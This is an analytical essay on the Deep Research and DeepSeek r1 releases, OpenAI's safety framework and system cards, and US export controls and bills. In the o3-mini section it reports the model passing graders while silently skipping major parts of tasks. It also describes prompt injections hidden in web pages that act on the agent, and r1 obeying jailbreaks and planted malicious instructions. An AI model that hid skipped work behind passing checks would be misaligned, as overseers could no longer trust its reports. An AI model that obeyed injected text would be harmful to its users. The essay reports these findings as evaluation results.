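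Mowshowitz had not yet bought the $200 subscription when he reviewed Deep Research, so he relied mostly on other people's experience. He concluded that it produced a lot of text, most of it accurate, but buried its insights among unimportant material without distinguishing the two. This helped him explain Cowen's enthusiasm. Cowen reads faster than anyone else Mowshowitz knows of, so the padding hardly slows him down. He also prefers formal sources and has long advised ignoring places like Substack and Reddit. One disappointed user had found that Deep Research could not open those sites, though Sokolowski's experience suggests that it could reach at least some of Reddit. Mowshowitz admitted that none of this explained why Cowen saw no errors, since someone who knows so many facts ought to catch more mistakes than other readers do.

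### Altman's estimate of what it could do

Altman estimated, as a "very approximate vibe", that Deep Research could do "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world". Mowshowitz thought 1% was about right if people used it well, but he would have said the same of o1-pro (the version of o1 for $200 subscribers) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a little supporting software. Poll respondents put the figure between 0.1% and 1%.

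Whether Altman's figure is right depends heavily on what counts as doing a task. OpenAI had domain experts grade the agent on difficult work from their own fields, and it passed only about 15% to 25% of the time. The pass rate followed a task's estimated economic value more closely than the hours a person would need, so a simple count of tasks is a poor guide to their value. Wildeford found that the agent could do a good part of an assistant's reading but not the assistant's job. On this evidence, Altman's figure is defensible for tasks where a useful first draft is enough, but too high for tasks that someone could hand over without checking the result.

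Altman also advertised the product as 50 cents of computing for $500 of value, and someone joked that DeepSeek would do it for 5 cents. Mowshowitz replied that the saving would hardly matter. If a report really is worth $500, the price of computing matters less than the effort of working out what to ask for and reading the result, and even a slight improvement in quality is worth more than the 45 cents saved.

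### Research agents in late 2026

OpenAI has since dealt with some of the early complaints. It opened Deep Research to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 25 February 2025 and to free users in April. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust, connect it to other apps, and interrupt it to change direction.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have since risen a long way. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.9% without tools. This is best compared with o1's 9.1%, since Deep Research had tools. Voss calls 46.9% the leading score of its kind, but Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

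OpenAI now measures agents on its own researchers' work, most of which involves code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

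The company's November figures count only work that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to an agent, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what researchers had delegated by August. Bills have also grown, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest users' consumption at up to $23,000 a day.

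Wildeford's distinction between doing an assistant's tasks and replacing the assistant still holds in at least one workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

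## How the safety of the two releases was judged

OpenAI published a system card with o3-mini on 31 January 2025. Two days later it released Deep Research, which ran on the stronger o3, without a system card. Outsiders could not check how OpenAI had applied its safety policy to the more capable product, and Mowshowitz thought the company had gone against the spirit of its public promises. DeepSeek had published no tests of dangerous capabilities when it released r1.

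### What OpenAI tested in o3-mini

OpenAI's policy was the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to gain resources and to speed up AI research. OpenAI's staff tested two versions of each model, one trained to help with any request and one meant for the public. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then rated each danger Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it was rated High or below. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, written when the policy appeared, Mowshowitz welcomed it but warned that it relied on OpenAI honouring the policy's spirit and not gaming the measurements.

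In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) rated the model Low risk for cyberattacks and Medium for everything else. It rated weapons Medium because o3-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though it could not enable non-experts to create one. On persuasion, o3-mini wrote arguments about as convincing as people's, but no more convincing than the best human writers'. In hacking competitions, it solved 21% of the professional-level challenges when given 12 attempts at each, which OpenAI considered too low for a Medium rating.

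These ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Ten nuclear and radiological specialists held 123 conversations with the unrestricted model and rated eight of the conversations High. Reviewers later downgraded all eight. To test persuasion, OpenAI had people grade the model's replies to posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The replies beat a randomly chosen human reply 80–90% of the time. Mowshowitz objected that this does not measure how often people change their minds.

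To be cautious, the committee gave the public version the same ratings as the unrestricted one. So o3-mini qualified for release based on its abilities, regardless of how well its safeguards worked.

o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for autonomy, mainly because it solved 61% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software. Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that autonomy had come out "Medium once again". OpenAI stopped short of a High rating because the model did badly on tests closer to real AI research. It completed none of a set of code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. On some longer tasks it passed the automatic grader, but staff who read the attempts found that it had silently skipped major parts, for example by installing an easier model than the one requested.

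Neither the 61% nor the 0% is a clean measure of the model. A slightly earlier version scored 61% using OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging. The version OpenAI meant to launch scored 39% with a simpler set-up, below o1's 48%. The model's trouble with its tools may explain part of the 0%. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with disclosing which version it had used for each test, whereas he wrote that it had run many tests of o1 on weaker early versions without disclosing this.

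### The missing card for Deep Research

Mowshowitz found nothing worrying in o3-mini on its own, but he argued that OpenAI also needed to test it inside an agent, because people build agents on top of models. OpenAI already had an agent, Deep Research, which scored twice as high as o3-mini on Humanity's Last Exam. He said OpenAI should have run the framework's tests on o3-mini inside Deep Research, and should do the same with every new model. The best evidence for this is in the o3-mini card, where a score rose from 39% to 61% alongside a better set of tools, and OpenAI based its rating on the 61%.

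Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had released a product built on o3 without a system card or any explanation of why there was none. He thought this went strongly against the spirit of two earlier sets of promises. In 2023 OpenAI and other companies had told the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new public releases, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 they made further promises of transparency.

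Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until October 2024, was disappointed that OpenAI had not published even a brief account of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI said it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks. Brundage could not tell whether it had so far run only automated tests, or whether it would withdraw the product if a later test rated its risk High. He supported releasing models in stages, but did not think this made any release acceptable as long as it was limited to customers paying $200 a month.

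OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it had tested the early version of o3 before the launch, rated it Medium risk and put it through internal reviews. It said it would publish a system card when it opened Deep Research to $20 Plus subscribers. Mowshowitz understood the company's position to be that it always tests before a release, even a limited one, but has to publish a report only when a model reaches Plus users, free users or developers.

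This distinction has some merit. Subscribers had 100 queries a month, each query was slow, and developers could not build the agent into their own software. Mowshowitz had some sympathy with the view that these limits made the product mostly harmless. But anyone could pay the $200, and a determined user could open several accounts. Although the limits are reasons to expect less harm from the release, they do not justify withholding test results that OpenAI already had.

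OpenAI itself had not followed this distinction a few weeks earlier. Operator, its agent for using websites, was also available only to $200 subscribers when it came out in January. Yet in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), dated 7 February, OpenAI listed a January system card for Operator and promised one for Deep Research before expanding access. The simplest explanation is that the Deep Research card was not ready, which would fit Mowshowitz's impression of a rushed launch. He asked how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure and with more at stake if it behaved like this now.

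### What the card of 25 February showed

OpenAI published the card, as promised, on the day it opened Deep Research to Plus subscribers. The committee had rated the agent Medium for all four dangers, so the release complied with the framework. OpenAI confirmed that it had run the framework's tests before the first launch and had spent the following weeks on more automated tests and human probing. It did not date the individual results, so it only partly answered Brundage's question about how much it knew on 2 February.

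The table compares the public versions of the two models. In the hacking tests, the models were allowed 12 attempts, and Deep Research had no web access.

| Test | o3-mini | Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 61% | 68% |
| OpenAI's own code changes | 0% | about 42% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 21% | 55% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 21% | 47% |

Deep Research was the first OpenAI model rated Medium risk for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz had expected browsing to make an agent much better at dangerous tasks, and with web access the model solved 70% of the professional hacking challenges. But past competitors had posted many of the solutions online, and the model had found some of them. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the professional success rate on a single try fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, which was within the margin of error of the rate without web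 access. So Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI needed to test the agent, but browsing did not make it better at hacking. Most of the gain over o3-mini must have come from the stronger model and its other tools.

Testing the agent also revealed dangers that hardly arise for a model on its own. A web page can contain hidden instructions, which the agent may follow as if they came from the user. The highest success rate for these attacks was 18.5% before OpenAI added safety training and 2.6% afterwards. OpenAI also stopped the agent from making up web addresses, because an attacker could have used one to steal a user's password.

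The autonomy rating is harder to accept. OpenAI had rated o3-mini below High because it did badly at real research work, most clearly shown by its 0% score on reproducing OpenAI's own code changes. Deep Research completed about 42% of them, yet OpenAI explained its Medium rating in almost the same words. The rating may still be right, since Deep Research won medals in only 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions, and reproducing single code changes falls far short of doing research. But because the score rose that far without affecting the rating or the reasons for it, outsiders cannot tell what result OpenAI would have counted as High.

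OpenAI's most serious finding was that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would warrant a High rating, and OpenAI expected its models to have it soon. It rated Deep Research Medium, for the same reason as o3-mini. A system card is meant to disclose such findings, but OpenAI published this one 23 days after releasing the product to subscribers.

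### The framework and the law since then

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released the finished o3, OpenAI replaced the rule that both models had passed. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the Low and Medium ratings because, OpenAI said, they had played no part in how it ran the policy. A model rated High now needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. The new version also narrows autonomy to self-improvement and defines High in that category as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This definition is clearer than anything in the February card, though it is still not a test score.

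The new version no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI reserved the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made mandatory testing voluntary. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem, but pointed out that the old Critical level described persuasion too powerful for any society to handle. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

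o3 itself did not reach High in any category. The first model to do so was ChatGPT agent in July 2025, for biology. OpenAI had no definite evidence that it had crossed the threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. ChatGPT agent combined Deep Research with Operator, so the first High went to the kind of product that Mowshowitz had wanted OpenAI to test.

The cyber ratings have risen furthest. OpenAI rated o3-mini Low in January 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High, and later in 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that its own tests supported the Critical rating. Under the second version of the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The release of any model rated High or above therefore depends on its safeguards, whereas o3-mini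 would have qualified for release without any.

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to publish safety results for "major deployments", which lets the company decide what counts as major. The day before, it had released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model.

The law now restricts releasing a model before publishing a safety report. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a report, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, by the time they release a new frontier model to others. The act makes no exception for models offered only through an expensive subscription. However, it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not published a figure for o3. If Deep Research came out today on a model above that threshold, OpenAI would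 have to publish a report by the time of release. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but under its code of practice the full report goes to regulators and the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than in OpenAI's own policy. It also brings back manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI has not yet set risk levels for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release works better than testing for it before.

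### How safe r1 was

Dario Amodei discussed DeepSeek that week on the podcast ChinaTalk. Anthropic regularly tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or with a search engine, and he said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested. He did not think the model was dangerous yet, but expected that later ones might be. According to *AI #102*, the first person to respond online said this sounded like an advertisement, and most of the others cheered DeepSeek for having no safeguards and insulted Amodei for wanting them.

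Later tests support Amodei, although he ran a competitor and gave no scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, the May 2025 update of r1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on r1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The agency has an interest in promoting American AI, but the gap seems too large for that to explain.

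DeepSeek's researchers judged r1 less harshly. In the revised r1 paper, they rated its safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with the filter that DeepSeek runs alongside it, though they acknowledged that jailbreaks worked. The filter protects only people who use DeepSeek's service, because anyone who downloads the weights can run r1 without it.

These tests measure what a model is willing to do, but the harm also depends on what it is able to do. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium risk, and r1 was about as capable as o1. If r1 was also comparable in dangerous knowledge, then r1 without refusals was comparable to an unrestricted Medium-risk model, which OpenAI's framework would have allowed the company to release. This fits Amodei's view that the danger lay in later models.

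### Measuring risk against other AIs

An open model with weak safeguards changes what other developers can claim about their own models. Mowshowitz quotes a post on this by Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Painter expected developers to stop arguing that their AI adds no risk compared with a world without AI, and to argue instead that it adds none compared with other AI. Every company could truthfully make the second claim while the total risk was high, so he thought the public deserved a clear distinction between the two.

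Ten weeks later OpenAI used both comparisons in the second version of its framework. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, to judge whether it is High for biology. But its committee also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

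Mowshowitz agreed with Painter only in part. He argued that releasing a model makes nothing worse if another company has already released a stronger one with the same protections. But he worried that two companies could each cite the other to justify continued releases, or that one could excuse a riskier model because its rival was about to release something similar. He would let a developer cite a model that was clearly riskier than its own, or nearly so, but not a similar one unless the developer was arguing that neither posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer comes close to this rule, but by itself it requires very little if the other model is like r1, whose filter any user can leave out.

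## Export controls and bills in Congress after r1

DeepSeek matched o1 more than two years after the United States first restricted China's supply of AI chips. Some commentators concluded that export controls could not work. Others, including two senators who called DeepSeek "an export control failure", concluded that the controls had been too weak and wanted them tightened.

### Whether the controls had failed

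Zeynep Tufekci argued against export controls in the *New York Times* essay that Mowshowitz had criticised over costs, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025). She argued that nuclear controls had worked because every bomb needs fissile material and only a few specialists could build one. AI was different, in her view, because its core idea dates from the 1940s, the expertise is spread around the world, and some models fit on a USB stick. She called containment a "self-serving fiction" that the industry had sold to politicians to hobble its competitors. She thought governments should instead secure their computer networks and prepare society for AI that was already good enough to change it.

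Mowshowitz agreed with Tufekci about the networks but not much else. In *AI #102* he replied that American companies still had the best models, and that no AI is "good enough" for long when everyone else's keeps improving. He also accused her of comparing v3's $6 million with $100 billion for Stargate, but neither figure appears in the reprint of her essay, where she acknowledges that DeepSeek may have spent more than it disclosed. The bigger problem with her essay is that she conflates containing models with restricting chips. Nobody can contain a model once its developer has published the weights, but export controls restrict chips, and Tufekci herself lists powerful graphics processors among the things that made modern AI possible. A country short of chips can download r1 and still struggle to train its successor or serve millions of users.

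Teortaxes accepted that chips matter but thought DeepSeek was probably efficient enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, with the chips it already had. On this view, the controls had "already failed". Mowshowitz thought this highly unlikely. Even if it were true, he argued, the United States would have started the controls "not a moment too soon" and should tighten them quickly, because the race would continue after AGI. An efficient company also loses more with each chip it cannot buy.

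No finding about DeepSeek's efficiency could count against this reply, because if DeepSeek needed many chips, the controls were holding it back, and if it needed few, each chip mattered more. Efficiency also helps Mowshowitz's case less than he suggests. If an American laboratory has ten times as many chips as DeepSeek and adopts DeepSeek's published methods, both get more from every chip, and the American lead is still ten to one.

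Mowshowitz's case for tightening export controls would be weaker if China could get enough chips anyway, through smuggling or from its own factories, or if extra chips stopped producing better models. It would also be weaker if the controls did more to build up China's chip industry than to slow its AI labs. He asked how fast an AGI could set up mass production of chips. If the answer is "very fast", restricting imported chips would soon stop mattering.

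### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Amodei gave the fullest defence of the controls in his 29 January essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He ran a competitor of DeepSeek, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it.

He begins by saying that AI gets steadily better as laboratories spend more on training. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower the cost of each level, so a method twice as efficient reaches 40% for $5 million. Laboratories spend the savings on training even smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much. Occasionally the kind of training also changes. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains.

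Amodei explains r1 with this last point. He thought any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model at that stage, but expected this to end quickly as spending rose. He considered v3 the real innovation, though he judged it close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Like SemiAnalysis, he assumed that costs fall fourfold each year. He also put v3 about a factor of two behind the best American models, so it would have been normal for v3 to cost eight times less to train than they did. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, v3 was about five times cheaper.

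Amodei thought that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and might take a commanding lead. If it did not, the United States and its allies would be ahead for at least a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

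Mowshowitz did not think DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips showed that the export controls had failed. The controls were never designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and $1 billion of trade is much easier to hide than $100 billion. He thought DeepSeek's mix of chips suggested that the controls were working, since without them the company would probably have had only H100s. The H100s were the only chips in the mix that must have been smuggled. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

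The argument about scale is persuasive, because a smuggling route that can supply one laboratory may be far too small to supply a country. Whether more chips would produce a lasting lead is much less certain, and Amodei calls it only a possibility. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite lesson from China's progress and argued that the rational American response was to collaborate.

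Miles Brundage took a position between the two in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. He called well-enforced controls "more important than ever" because reasoning models need a lot of computing power whenever someone uses them, which he thought was probably why DeepSeek had trouble serving its new users. But he did not expect the controls to give the United States a monopoly, because other companies had always caught up with OpenAI within a few years at most, and usually within months, often for much less money. Even in second place, China would gain great military and economic power from AI, so he wanted the two countries to compete but cooperate on dangerous capabilities and on rules for military AI.

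In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Dean Ball (2025), then a research fellow at George Mason University, expected less of the controls than Amodei did. He thought they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular score, partly because a company can train its model cheaply on a better model's output. But he thought they could limit how many people and businesses China could serve with AI, and that the economic and military benefits would come from serving many of them. If he is right, r1 is weak evidence of whether the controls work.

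### The "missile gap" and the shortage of electricity

The investor Marc Andreessen had called r1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). Garrison Lovely, a journalist, thought Andreessen was promoting his own investments, and suggested a different Cold War comparison. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but by 1961 American intelligence had confirmed that the United States had dozens of missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Lovely saw the same thing happening with OpenAI, which wanted $175 billion of spending on infrastructure. Its chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" with China while admitting that America was ahead.

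Mowshowitz thought Lovely's comparison was the right one, but added that it would be reasonable to warn about losing a lead in computing. His worry was a shortage of electricity. China kept building power stations and America did not, so America would be "in deep trouble" if electricity ever replaced chips as the main constraint.

In early 2025 chips were still the tighter constraint on China. Amodei considered the best Chinese AI chips, made by Huawei, much less capable than Nvidia's. No noteworthy clusters of Huawei chips existed outside China, which he took as a sign that China was struggling to meet demand at home. This supports Lovely's view of who was ahead, but it does not test Mowshowitz's warning about what would happen once chips were plentiful.

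### Chip rules since 2025

On 3 February 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Warren and Hawley (2025) argued that the first controls, in 2022, had left a loophole for the H800, and that lobbying by Nvidia and others had delayed the correction for over a year while Chinese companies stockpiled chips. This is hard to reconcile, at least for chipmakers, with Tufekci's claim that industry had wanted the restrictions. The senators asked Lutnick to restrict the H20, act against smuggling and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January to regulate exports of advanced AI chips worldwide.

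The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but reversed the decision that summer. Senator Warner's office (2025) published a letter in which Democratic senators, including Warren, pointed out that the administration had called Chinese access to such chips a serious security risk only three months earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025) reported that Hawley called the reversal "not my favorite thing" when speaking to reporters. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that by June 2025 Lutnick had said he would not enforce the Diffusion Rule while his department prepared a replacement.

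In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* (Yang, 2025) described it as more powerful than any chip the controls then allowed. The H200 has more memory than the H100, which the United States banned from sale to China in 2022, and the same computing power. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing such sales case by case. The newer Blackwell chips could still not be sold to China.

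### What Hawley's bill would have banned

Hawley had also introduced a much broader bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on 29 January. It had four main prohibitions:

| Prohibited | Starting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China | 180 days after enactment | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, if wilful |
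| Exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China | 180 days after enactment | The same |
| AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, and transfers of research information | No delay stated | Fines of $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals, and loss of federal contracts and grants |
| Investing in or lending to certain Chinese companies that work on AI | One year after enactment | Those of existing sanctions law |

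The prison terms come from the U.S. Code's existing penalties for breaking export rules. The research ban carried no prison term, but the bill would have let the government deport non-citizens who violated it. The investment ban was narrower than Hawley's summary suggested, covering only companies that also helped China's military or its surveillance, or that were implicated in human rights abuses.

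The bill applied to AI models regardless of how capable they were or how much computing or money had gone into them. Its definition of AI included any software "that uses computation" to make or aid decisions, collect data or interact with people. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, concluded that this covered all software. They pointed out that PyTorch, the most widely used software library for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese organisations, so American companies could hardly avoid importing Chinese work. They also argued that an American who posted code publicly would be exporting it as soon as a Chinese institution downloaded it.

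TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading r1. Mowshowitz wrote more cautiously that a download could "plausibly" bring 20 years in prison. The bill uses an existing law's definition of "export" but does not define "importation", and it leaves the details to regulations written by the commerce secretary. Downloading the weights from a server in China, knowing that this was illegal, looks like a crime under the text. Downloading them from an American server, or continuing to run a copy already in the country, is harder to call importation. A prison sentence would have required a wilful violation.

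Senator Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that every dollar and "gig of data" going into Chinese AI would be used against the United States, and that America had to cut China off from American ingenuity. These are reasons to restrict exports, investment and perhaps DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. They hardly apply to someone who downloads r1 for free and runs it on their own computer, since no money or data goes to China. Mowshowitz thought the import ban made no sense and was happy for Americans to download whatever China offered.

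Mowshowitz blamed Hawley's bill partly on Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models. He argued that the veto had left a vacuum, which people hostile to China were now filling with proposals that both sides of the SB 1047 debate would consider far worse. He was right about the contrast between the two bills, since SB 1047 had the thresholds that Hawley's lacked. But a state law on safety testing would not have answered Hawley's complaint about China, so it is hard to see why it would have stopped him.

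WTFVote's page on the act (2025) lists no action after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. California has since passed its weaker transparency law.

### Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments moved faster to restrict DeepSeek on their own devices. By the time *AI #102* appeared, the US military had banned DeepSeek. Global Democracy Coalition's *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* lists early moves to block it in Australia, Italy, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, mostly in government settings. Mowshowitz supported the military's ban for any version hosted in China, but saw no reason the military could not run its own copy. In December 2025, Congress passed an annual defence act that required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

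Bans on government devices did not stop private companies from using the model, and Tufekci noted in her essay that many AI companies were already building on it.

### OpenAI's return to open models

OpenAI had begun to reconsider its position on open models within two weeks of r1's release. Altman admitted on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not their highest priority. Mowshowitz's review of o3-mini objected to both the phrase and the policy it implied. He argued that saying one side will win is a way of threatening people into joining it, and is quite different from saying that it is right. He also thought the concession would gain Altman nothing, since supporters of open models would accept only total surrender. He did not object to the statement by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief,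 who said only that the company had released older models before and was considering releasing more.

OpenAI's later releases were closer to Weil's answer than to Altman's. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it released GPT-5, its new leading model, without the weights. Ball had complained in January that Meta was the only American company answering China with leading open models. OpenAI had now joined Meta, though not with its best model.

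### Whether DeepSeek would fall further behind

Peter Wildeford estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek was six to eight months behind OpenAI. He predicted it might fall further behind because it had less money and fewer chips, and reasoning models were unusually easy to copy at the time. Mowshowitz added that DeepSeek had published much of what made it special and would have to keep finding new advantages.

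Amodei and Ball also expected the gap to widen, at least in computing power. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, but thought the controls would make the difference much larger in the next generation of data centres. Ball thought the American lead could grow as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread.

All three were counting on China to stay short of chips. The United States later relaxed its rules on the H20 and the H200, so even if DeepSeek kept pace, that would not prove that strict controls fail.
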